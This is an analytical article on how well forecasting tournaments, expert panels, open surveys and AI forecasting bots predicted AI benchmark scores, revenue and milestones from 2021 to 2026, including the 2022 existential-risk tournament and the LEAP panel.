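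The skilled forecaster Robert de Neufville had written in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In de Neufville (2026), *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written two weeks before the Cup ended, that judgment had changed: AI agents were now close, and held five of the top ten places. (De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds such agents.)

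The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, using a continuously updated set of yes/no questions. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has adjusted for the change in questions since then.

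Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast*, pointing out that some of the questions ForecastBench takes from prediction markets can be answered from sports or climate records. It also asked whether the leading systems forecast independently or mostly repeat market prices, since GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Copying is less of a concern in the Metaculus contests, where the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. But it matters a lot for anyone adding bots to a crowd, because a bot that copies the crowd's forecast contributes nothing to it.

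### What cheap forecasters change for a small contest

A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, while the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast that takes ten minutes. Ten FutureSearch forecasts would cost a small fraction of the $500 or so in prize money that each 2022 question in Steinhardt's contest probably carried. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialised systems. An organiser with four human entrants therefore no longer has to rely on their forecasts alone.

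How much the bots improve a crowd's forecast depends on how similar they are to each other. In the spring season, the ten highest-ranked independent bot makers who answered a Metaculus survey all reported using GPT-5.2 or a later model from the same series. Suppose twenty bots are each as accurate as the people in the earlier example, but their errors have a correlation of 0.8 with each other (a guess) and 0.3 with the people's errors. Adding all twenty to a crowd of ten people, with equal weights, raises the typical error from 9.1 points to 11.0. Averaging the bots first and counting the result as one extra person lowers the error from 9.1 to 9.0.

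Contest rules also need to account for bots. A bot that can see the crowd's forecast can earn a decent score by copying it, and letting bots win prizes leaves less money for the people whose independent research the organiser is paying for. The Metaculus Cup lets bots compete but divides its $5,000 among the human participants only.

The contests so far hardly test whether bots share people's mistakes about AI progress. The Cup runs for four months, and its questions range from oil prices to a hantavirus outbreak. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI startup Mantic, thinks human judgment still has an edge in forecasts years ahead, but good AI forecasters have not existed long enough to check.

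One reason to expect the same mistakes is that in the spring Metaculus reminded its own bots, in their prompt, that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is sensible for most questions, but for the MATH benchmark in 2021 it would have pointed to a score near 7%.

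## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that avoided most of the weaknesses Steinhardt had suspected in Hypermind's contest. The institute recruited proven forecasters and AI specialists, offered them thousands of dollars each and let them enter distributions of any width. The tournament was mainly about the risk of a global catastrophe by 2100 from AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other causes. But the institute also asked participants to forecast the state of the art on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY in 2024 and 2030, and the 2024 results are now known.

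### Who took part

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (A post that Hadshar wrote with the institute swaps the two numbers, but its table shows 88 superforecasters answering the questions on AI risk.) The superforecasters got that label in earlier research by making accurate short-run forecasts, over a year or two, of things like foreign elections and the price of gold.

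About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The institute ended up with 32 specialists in AI, 12 each in biological and nuclear risks, 9 in climate, and 15 people who study long-run risks in general.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, calls the participants a convenience sample because they were people willing to spend four months forecasting (interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement worry about AI.

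It is unclear how much the AI specialists knew about building AI. The institute says its experts included well-published researchers from leading laboratories. But Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted at length in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants.

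### Four stages and a typed forecast

In the first stage, everyone forecast alone. The institute then formed separate teams of superforecasters and of experts and asked them to revise their forecasts. Next it merged superforecaster teams with expert teams so that the two groups could argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants also wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts.

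Participants had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. The organisers asked people to concentrate on at least 15 questions, and McCluskey thought the discussion was spread too thinly over all 59. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. One participant recalled that by the time the two groups met, they had been working on the tournament for months and no longer had to post in the forum. Karger, who read the discussions, told Rodriguez and Harris that some exchanges were excellent and others felt like two ten-year-olds arguing. A question about a mathematics benchmark may therefore have received little debate.

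On numerical questions, participants typed in percentiles, such as their median and 95th percentile, instead of shaping a curve, so they could record a small chance of a breakthrough on MATH. Hypermind's single curve did not allow this. If the tournament's intervals were too narrow, it was because of what the forecasters believed, not because the format capped the width.

### What the institute paid for

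The call for participants offered each person $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks. Someone who worked the minimum hours for the minimum pay would have made $42 to $56 an hour. In Steinhardt's contest, the prizes for a question due in 2022 probably came to about $8 per person.

For questions that would resolve by 2030, the institute held money in escrow to pay accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030, based on a proper scoring rule. The bonuses covered the benchmark questions, though participants had to wait about two years to be rewarded for a good forecast about 2024. The institute also gave prizes for written arguments that helped others forecast better.

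Forecasters can't wait until 2100 to be paid for accuracy, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for the later dates. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the basic version, in which the organiser randomly assigns skilled forecasters to separate teams and pays each team for predicting the other's median forecast. If the teams can't communicate, each team's best strategy is to work out what a careful group would conclude, which is usually its own best estimate of the truth. The method fails if teams collude, or if everyone expects the others to make a lazy guess and so makes the same one.

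Karger described an experiment that tested both kinds of payment on 1,500 members of the public. A third got no reward for accuracy, a third earned money for accurate forecasts, and a third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid group. Paying for accuracy can therefore help, at least with ordinary people on short-run questions. But the experiment only compared paying people with not paying them, so it doesn't show that paying $2,000 produces better forecasts than paying $80.

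### The first MATH forecast and Minerva

The typical first-stage forecast dates from July 2022, just after Google announced Minerva's 50.3% on MATH. The superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, so they gave only about a one-in-twenty chance that any system would score above 55% within two years, although Minerva was already within five points of that.

Most of them had evidently not heard about Minerva. Some may have run out of time to research the question, since they had dozens of others to answer. The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher, perhaps because they had better judgment, or perhaps just because they follow AI research and were more likely to have seen the announcement.

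The superforecasters' error was similar to that of Hypermind's crowd, which a year earlier had forecast a MATH score of 31% for 2024. The superforecasters had good track records and higher pay, and they could enter any 95th percentile they chose, but they still thought large gains on MATH were very unlikely until one happened.

By the final stage, around October, the superforecasters had raised their MATH forecasts a great deal, apparently because of Minerva's published score, although their 95th percentile stayed below the experts' 95%. One participant cited the first results of Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". Forecasts of catastrophe, the tournament's main subject, apparently changed less despite months of debate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that few people changed their minds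 on that subject, even among the most active participants and with money on offer for persuading others.

### How the 2024 benchmark forecasts turned out

In September 2025, the institute scored the 38 questions that had resolved, out of 172. (The 172 probably count each date of a question separately, since McCluskey put the number of questions at 59.) The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the benchmark results:

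| Benchmark | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

For a numerical score, these figures are most likely the probabilities the groups gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. The experts' MATH forecast fits that reading, since their median was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%, and a straight line between those points gives about a 21.4% chance of a score of 89.5% or more. The record in June 2024 was probably around 91%.

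If so, a higher probability in the table is not always better, because a forecast centred on the result would show 50% and one that was far too optimistic would show nearly 100%. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY was therefore close to ideal. On MATH and MMLU, the results fell at about the 79th and 75th percentiles of the experts' forecasts, which is higher than ideal but not surprising. For the superforecasters, the results fell at about the 91st percentile on MATH, the 93rd on MMLU and the 80th on QuALITY.

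Three results are a small sample. If they were independent, a perfectly calibrated crowd would underestimate progress as badly as the superforecasters did about 4% of the time, and as badly as the experts did about 28% of the time, according to Fisher's method, a standard way to combine probabilities. Both percentages should be higher, because one strong language model can raise all three records at once. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that the superforecasters expected too little progress, but only weak evidence that the experts did.

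The superforecasters' miss was also smaller than it seemed in 2023. Steinhardt ranked them below the experts that year, partly because Metaculus gave the MMLU result an even chance of exceeding the superforecasters' 95th percentile. Judging by the 7.2% in the table, the result appears to have fallen just below that percentile.

The institute's average probabilities for AI progress were 24.6% for experts and 9.7% for superforecasters. These averages include a fourth question, on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which both groups had thought unlikely. Unlike the benchmark questions, this one had a yes-or-no outcome, so a higher probability was better. The averages therefore mix two kinds of probability and make the benchmark forecasts look somewhat worse than they were.

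The superforecasters also underestimated spending. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, but Astral Codex Ten noted in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost $63 million, according to a leak.

### Experts, superforecasters and the two simple rules

According to McCluskey, the superforecasters expected less partly because many of them suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment with AI before. McCluskey could not get them to look closely enough to see why that might be wrong. Generalists who distrust bold claims about new technology are usually right, but that habit probably made the superforecasters slow to believe in language models. The groups differed mostly on how fast progress would come, since their benchmark forecasts for 2030 were nearly the same.

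On the climate questions, the superforecasters were closer than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against medians of 0.32 million and 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields but were closer only on AI, so the AI experts' advantage on MATH may owe as much to general optimism about their own field as to insight into it.

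These differences largely cancelled out. Across all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile. That is too small to distinguish from luck. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Yet neither experts nor superforecasters individually beat two simple rules, one that forecasts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and both rules do well on those.

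On the MATH benchmark, a forecast of no change after Minerva would have given 50.3% for June 2024, about 40 points too low. The straight trend line that Steinhardt's group had considered in 2022 would have passed 100% before the end of 2023, so someone following it would have had to forecast a perfect score, about 9 points too high. The experts' median forecast of 80% was about 11 points too low. The trend line would have done roughly as well as the experts, but neither was very accurate.

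### Why the median helped and still missed

The median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a typical participant from the 50th to the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

A gain this large is compatible with a poor forecast on AI benchmarks. Suppose five people forecast a score of 40, 50, 58, 70 and 85. If the result is 60, they are off by 13.4 points on average, while their median, 58, is off by only 2. If the result is 90, they are off by 29.4 points on average and the median is off by 32. Taking the median helps in the first case because some forecasts are too high and others too low, but it gains nothing in the second, where everyone is too low.

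Averaging does not remove this shared bias, which was considerable in forecasts on the benchmark questions, especially among the superforecasters. The three benchmarks make up only 8% of the 38 resolved questions, so a method can fail on all three and still have an excellent overall score. A panel's average record therefore mostly reflects its accuracy on topics other than AI progress.

The institute found that participants' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the long-run risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The 38 results therefore give little reason to prefer either the superforecasters' median estimate of a 0.38% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 or the AI experts' 3%.

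## The AI Digest survey and the LEAP expert panel, 2025 and 2026

Most questions in Steinhardt's Hypermind contest and the Metaculus tournament had between 25 and 100 forecasters. Two later projects each asked several hundred people about AI benchmarks, which gives a rough check on whether a bigger crowd would have prevented the earlier errors. The AI Digest survey was an open online survey about 2025. The LEAP panel, which began in mid-2025, consists of invited experts who are paid for each survey they complete.

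### An open survey at the end of 2024

AI Digest, a website that explains and demonstrates AI, ran the open survey with the AI Futures Project, the group that later published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) write in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they promoted the survey on Twitter, on a mailing list and through their own networks. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and they kept 421 respondents after filtering. Lifland had complained about the width cap on Hypermind's form. Here, people gave a median for each quantity and could add an 80% credible interval. Every question was optional. The organisers mention a public leaderboard but no prize money.

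Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scored the survey together with the organisers. The respondents were a self-selected and unusual group. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

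| Question for 31 December 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, seven machine learning research tasks (1 = an expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, 40 tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
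| FrontierMath, several hundred very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (one month's revenue times 12) | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the survey's median forecast missed by an average of 10 points, while the scores rose by about 40. Hypermind's crowd missed by an average of 13.5 points in June 2022, when scores on two of its four benchmarks barely changed. The 2025 survey was therefore a clear improvement, though four of the five benchmark results were still above the median forecast, two of them only slightly.

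Two of the results are less certain than they appear. The RE-Bench score comes from running Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thought that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after the change are not fully comparable. Epoch AI first recorded an OSWorld result of 66.3% and corrected it to 72.6% after publishing, which doubled the forecasters' error from 6.3 points to 12.6.

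Respondents' 80% intervals were well calibrated on benchmarks, whereas Hypermind's crowd had been far too confident. On average, 81% of the intervals contained the result, ranging from 70% to 87% depending on the benchmark. But little more than a third of respondents to each question gave a usable interval, and they were probably the more careful ones. On revenue, only 58% of the intervals contained the result.

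### Why respondents missed on Cybench and revenue

A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts, and Epoch AI found two main mistakes in their explanations. Some said only that the tasks were hard, without extending the trend in the scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that does well on a hacking test invites scrutiny, but the companies did publish them.

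The organisers had also told all respondents that the record was 35%, not knowing that the US government's AI Safety Institute had tested OpenAI's o1 and got 45%. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, which would have given 72% if added to 45%. The outdated figure may therefore account for about half of the 20-point miss.

Revenue forecasts had the largest proportional error. One possible explanation is that people misread the question and forecast the year's total revenue, which would be lower than December's revenue times 12. Epoch AI checked the 33 written rationales and found that nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two clearly referred to the full year, and 22 were too vague to tell. Lifland pointed out that the misreading should hardly matter, since the figures on the page were annualised and anyone who multiplied them by a growth rate would have produced an annualised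 forecast.

The starting value was out of date here too. The $4.7 billion relied on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, and the true total at the end of that year was around $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow about 3.4 times, which would have taken $6.4 billion to nearly $22 billion, still $8 billion short. Most of the error came from underestimating growth. Revenue grew about 4.8 times, while many respondents were extrapolating growth of two or three times.

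On SWE-bench Verified, many respondents started from a value that was too high, the 71.7% that OpenAI announced for its o3 model while the survey was open. Binksmith and colleagues later excluded that score because o3 had been allowed five attempts at each problem, and put the eligible record for December 2024 at 62%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 7 points too high. On Cybench, revenue and SWE-bench Verified, the forecast erred in the same direction as the starting value. Three cases can't prove that the starting values caused the errors, but they fit the suspicion that Hypermind's display of current scores had pulled its forecasters towards them.

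Respondents also forecast what share of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was a rise from under 0.5% to 2%, but the actual figure was about 0.6%. Epoch AI's author interpreted this as technologists overestimating how much other people think about technology.

Respondents answered yes/no questions on whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave 60% to a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and only 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. In May 2025, the organisers had expected to leave the weapons question unresolved because OpenAI had rewritten its rating system in April. Without that question, the average would have been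 0.14. A company's own categories are a poor basis for a forecasting question because the company can change them at any time.

### How the FrontierMath median came out right

The 40% forecast for FrontierMath, which looks like the survey's best result, combines two groups of people who were both wrong. One group answered before OpenAI announced o3 in late December 2024, and the other answered in the month after. The best score on the benchmark was 2% when the survey opened, and o3 scored around 25%.

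Epoch AI puts the median forecast made before the o3 announcement about 30 below the eventual result, and the median made after it about 10 above. These must be percentage points, since Binksmith and colleagues report that o3's 24% had already beaten the earlier group's median. So the earlier group expected something like 10%, and the later group about 50%. Of the 413 people on the leaderboard, 138 forecast before the announcement and 275 after it. The median of all the forecasts fell between the two groups' medians and almost exactly matched the result.

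If the organisers had closed the survey in mid-December, their FrontierMath forecast would have missed by about 30 points, not far from Hypermind's 38-point miss on MATH. A few weeks of news changed the forecast far more than a larger crowd could have. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) put the same question to a much smaller crowd. Early in 2025 it had 15 forecasters and a median of 65.7%, with the middle half of the probability between 52% and 78.5%. The result was below that range. Metaculus later showed 42.4% from 22 forecasters, but they could keep updating all year, so the later figure is weak evidence of foresight.

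After o3, the 15 people on Metaculus overshot by 25 points, and the survey's 275 later respondents overshot by about 10. The larger group was closer, but it included people who had seen the news from several angles and had not necessarily forecast on the same day. Overshooting was common among specialists too. Epoch AI's analysis predicted in May 2025 that scores would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and considered 75% a reasonable forecast.

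### An invited panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament on existential risk, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the panel's first three monthly surveys. By the end of the third, 339 experts had completed at least one: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The institute also enrolled 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

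To limit self-selection, the institute invited experts from lists of highly cited researchers, authors of top-rated conference papers, staff of companies that build leading models, economists who study technology, and researchers at policy institutes. Invited people could recommend others. Even so, 28% of the experts who answered had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those on the original lists, and 8% worked at a top AI laboratory, compared with 18% on the lists. When the institute reweighted the answers to match the lists, its results hardly changed.

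Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of twelve surveys, or about $167 per survey. Superforecasters get half as much, and members of the public get $8. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, which works out at more than $200 an hour. Each survey has only five or six questions, so an expert spends perhaps eight minutes on each question. Participants can also win prizes for accuracy, judged by proper scoring rules, and for the best written explanations. No contest described so far paid ordinary participants as well for their time.

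For numerical questions, panelists enter their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Unlike Hypermind's form, this lets them make the range as wide as they like, but it doesn't record how they spread probability below the 25th percentile or above the 75th. Someone who sees a one-in-ten chance of a sudden jump can only show it by raising their 75th percentile. The institute therefore has to assume a shape for the tails when it combines the answers.

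### Three forecasts that events overtook

LEAP's reports give the following medians for its experts on three measures of AI ability.

| Measure | When the institute asked | Record at the time | Median expert forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Summer 2025 | 19% | 75% by end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | November to December 2025 | about 7% | 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
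| METR time horizon at 80% success | April to May 2026 | 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours before the survey closed |

On FrontierMath, AI systems passed the median expert's 2030 forecast more than four years early. The public's median forecast for 2030 was 50%. About 23% of the experts expected a score of at least 90% by 2030, but most of them expected it around the end of the decade.

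The 94% comes from Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025 and later checked the forecasts against events. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls entering 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most. Murphy and colleagues chart the panel's FrontierMath forecasts for the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, so Todd may have the year slightly wrong. His forecast was 9 points too low if it was for 2025, and more than 60 points too low if it was for 2026 or 2027.

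The panel forecast the score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark for AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed on 20 December 2025. The median expert had not expected that score until five years later. Todd had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, again well above the average, and gives the record at the end of 2025 as 53%.

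Part of that jump may be noise. A reader of the institute's post noted that the score was based on 15 problems. Each problem is worth almost 7 points, and a score of 53% would mean solving eight. Before GPT-5.2, the best models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14%, the median forecast for 2026, would solve five or more of the 15 about one time in twenty. The record is the best score of any model, and the benchmark's makers keep adding new sets of problems, so lucky runs push it up over time. The forecasters needed to allow for this, but probably few did.

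METR, a research organisation, measures the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete. It times human experts on the tasks, then finds the length at which a model succeeds at a set rate, here 80%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed and nearly eight months before the end of the year, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

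To go from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December, the time horizon would have to double about every seven months, close to its average pace since 2019. The median expert seems to have extended the long-run trend, even though there were already signs that it had sped up. Todd admits to a similar mistake in early 2025, when it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last and many of Todd's forecasts fell between the two trends. Todd's forecast on this question, 6 hours, was better.

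Todd also describes a mistake about growth rates. When scores grow by a steady multiple, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size of step as one from 10% to 20%, but Todd had treated it as equivalent to a rise from 10% to 12%. This explains many forecasts that were too low, but not how fast FrontierMath scores rose in 2026. A score can't keep doubling as it nears 100%, so odds are a better scale there. The odds of solving a problem nearly tripled in about half a year, as the score rose from 19% in the summer of 2025 to 40.7% in December. At that pace the score would have been around 78% in September 2026, still 16 points below the record.

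Company revenue also grew faster than the panel expected. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may turn out too high.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did better but were still too slow, and that the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. The direction of the error is well supported, but the ranking is less so because Todd chose which questions to show and has argued publicly since March 2025 for a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. On METR's benchmark, superforecasters were slightly ahead of the experts. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2028, while the experts expected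 this by 2030 and the public by 2037.

### Why the survey beat the panel on FrontierMath

Todd's figure of 32% was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, whichever year the figure was for. AI Digest's median respondent had forecast 40% for the end of 2025. So a self-selected group of mostly junior people, most of whom answered by January 2025, came closer to Todd's figure than well-paid experts who answered at least five months later.

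The makeup of the AI Digest group surely mattered. People who expected fast progress signed up, and progress was fast. A survey that recruits such people will tend to look worse in a slow year. But the survey's own data suggest that individual optimism did not make for better forecasts. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher numbers on FrontierMath than those who expected them later, and they scored slightly worse across the five benchmarks, by an amount that chance could easily explain. Reweighting the LEAP experts to reduce the share with ties to effective altruism made no meaningful difference to the panel's medians.

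The starting values were probably at least as important. Most AI Digest respondents had just seen the record rise from 2% to about 25% in a month. LEAP's panelists saw a record of 19%, lower than the figure the press had reported half a year earlier, so progress would have looked stalled to someone checking the history.

It wasn't stuck. The two numbers came from different tests. OpenAI ran o3 itself and reported about 25%, while Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath and keeps most of its problems private, got 18.7% for the highest-scoring version of o3 that it tested. Epoch AI's own runs also settled the AI Digest question. Had the organisers known to show 18.7% instead of 24%, and had the later respondents expected the same gain of about 26 points, their median would have been around 45% instead of 50%, closer to the result. The same change of yardstick that made the survey's late respondents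 overshoot may have made LEAP's panelists too cautious. (OpenAI also paid for the benchmark's creation and, as Epoch AI states, has exclusive access to a subset of the problems, which is one more reason not to mix its scores with anyone else's.)

LEAP's question about work shows the same weakness. Panelists saw a figure of 2% for the share of US working hours that involved generative AI, from an early draft of an economics paper. A later draft gave a range from 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%, so the figure they saw was probably half of what it should have been. According to Todd, most panelists forecast about 4% for the end of 2025, double the figure they saw, and the actual share was 5.7%.

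The survey's 40% median also depended on how many people happened to answer before o3. With a different mix of earlier and later respondents, it could have been anywhere between about 10% and 50%.

### A question about the panel itself

LEAP's first survey also asked about progress in general, describing slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compresses years of research into days. The institute reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. Many readers would have taken that figure as the experts' estimate of how likely such a world is.

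The experts had answered something else. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, sets out three questions that the report had run together:

- how likely rapid progress is;
- how likely it is that the panel, when asked in 2030, will mostly choose "rapid";
- what percentage of panelists will choose "rapid" in 2030.

The institute had asked the third question, described the second in a footnote and reported the answers as if they were to the first. titotal, a blogger on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits another user, Yarrow Bouchard, with spotting the problem.

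An expert's best forecast of the vote share can be far from the probability they give to rapid progress. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expert's expected vote share is 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36%. That is the best answer under squared error, which the institute used for scoring. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 20%. If an expert with the same view of the panel entered 23% under squared-error scoring, that would imply they gave rapid progress only about a 4% chance.

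Nobody can apply that correction to the published number, because it's unclear which question people thought they were answering. The scenario descriptions ran to three and a half pages and didn't repeat the question at the end, and at least one superforecaster on the panel has admitted misreading it. The institute had already dropped another question, about AI in schools, because so many people had misunderstood it.

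The institute changed the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design, arguing that no one can objectively settle whether progress was rapid, and that asking about the panel's later votes, which can be counted, lets it pay for accuracy. Ezra Karger added that such a question separates a stubborn expert's own view from a forecast of what the expert's peers will conclude. Karger also objected that the report's main findings did not depend on this question, which was one of 18. titotal accepted that, and recommended also asking for the probability of the scenario itself, even though no one can score the answers.

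The institute's later question on human-level AI partly avoids this problem. In spring 2026 it asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree, at some point before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert said 80%. This is a probability, but of a vote among panelists, and the institute presented it in its headline as most experts expecting such AI before 2100.

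### The survey for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project opened a second survey at the turn of the year and closed it on 25 January 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's post *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, it asked about benchmark scores, revenues, how much AI speeds up people's work, and public opinion. The post also argues that AI is "naively" on track for human-level machines in 2030, because respondents to the first survey were about right on benchmarks and their median date for such machines was 2030. The first survey's scores give little support to that argument, because respondents with later dates forecast the benchmarks just as well, and people can agree about next year's scores while disagreeing about how much high scores mean.

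The organisers will settle the new questions using values as of 31 December 2026, and don't appear to have published the respondents' medians. The best evidence on how the survey is going is therefore indirect and concerns one question, how fast METR's time horizon doubles in 2026. That question asks for a growth rate, which avoids the ceiling on a percentage score.

In March, traders on Manifold's play-money copy of that question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, gave a 53% chance to a doubling time under four months and 5% to one over seven months, roughly the pace of 2019 to 2025. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the first survey, had forecast in January that the time horizon at 50% success would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) explains that the best model then managed about five hours, and that the old trend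 pointed to a little under 20 by the end of the year. Reaching 24 would take a doubling every five months or so. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by early March this forecast already looked clearly too low. Survey respondents who gave forecasts close to the old trend have probably repeated the error of Hypermind's crowd, while those who took the previous year's pace as a minimum are likely to be closer to the result.

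## Forecasts of an olympiad gold medal and of a Millennium Prize proof by AI

The crowds described so far mostly answered different questions, so differences in their accuracy could come from the questions. Two milestones in mathematics allow a closer comparison because, for each, several crowds forecast roughly the same event. One was an AI scoring well enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for secondary-school students. The other was an AI solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000.

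Olympiad contestants write full proofs for six problems, each worth up to 7 points, over two days with 4.5 hours each day. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42, a silver-medal score, though they took longer than contestants are allowed. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had scored 35, exactly the cutoff for gold that year. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Both models solved every problem except the sixth.

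### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* opened in March 2021. After Minerva's MATH result in June 2022, one reader of Steinhardt's first review was surprised that the forecast had barely moved. Another replied that it had gone from about ten years away to about seven, which would be around 2029. AI reached gold-medal scores in 2025.

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI risk researchers who disagree about how suddenly AI will improve, argued about the olympiad in November 2021. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) turned the argument into a public bet. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at an olympiad between 2022 and 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. They staked no money, only credit measured in bits. Yudkowsky would gain one bit if an AI won gold, and Christiano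 would gain an eighth of a bit if none did. These amounts are the differences between their base-2 log scores, log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 and log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13.

Christiano at first thought 2025 was out of reach. He raised his estimate after looking at past problems and medal cutoffs, because some olympiad problems, including many in geometry, are much easier for machines than for people. A program that could solve only those might win gold in a lucky year.

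One of Manifold's founders then opened a market on the bet. One trader soon pushed the price down from 58% to 40%. The trade seemed "like a steal", but the trader complained that it would lock up money for years. Manifold was considering interest-free loans to reduce this problem. Even at 40%, the price was more than twice Yudkowsky's figure.

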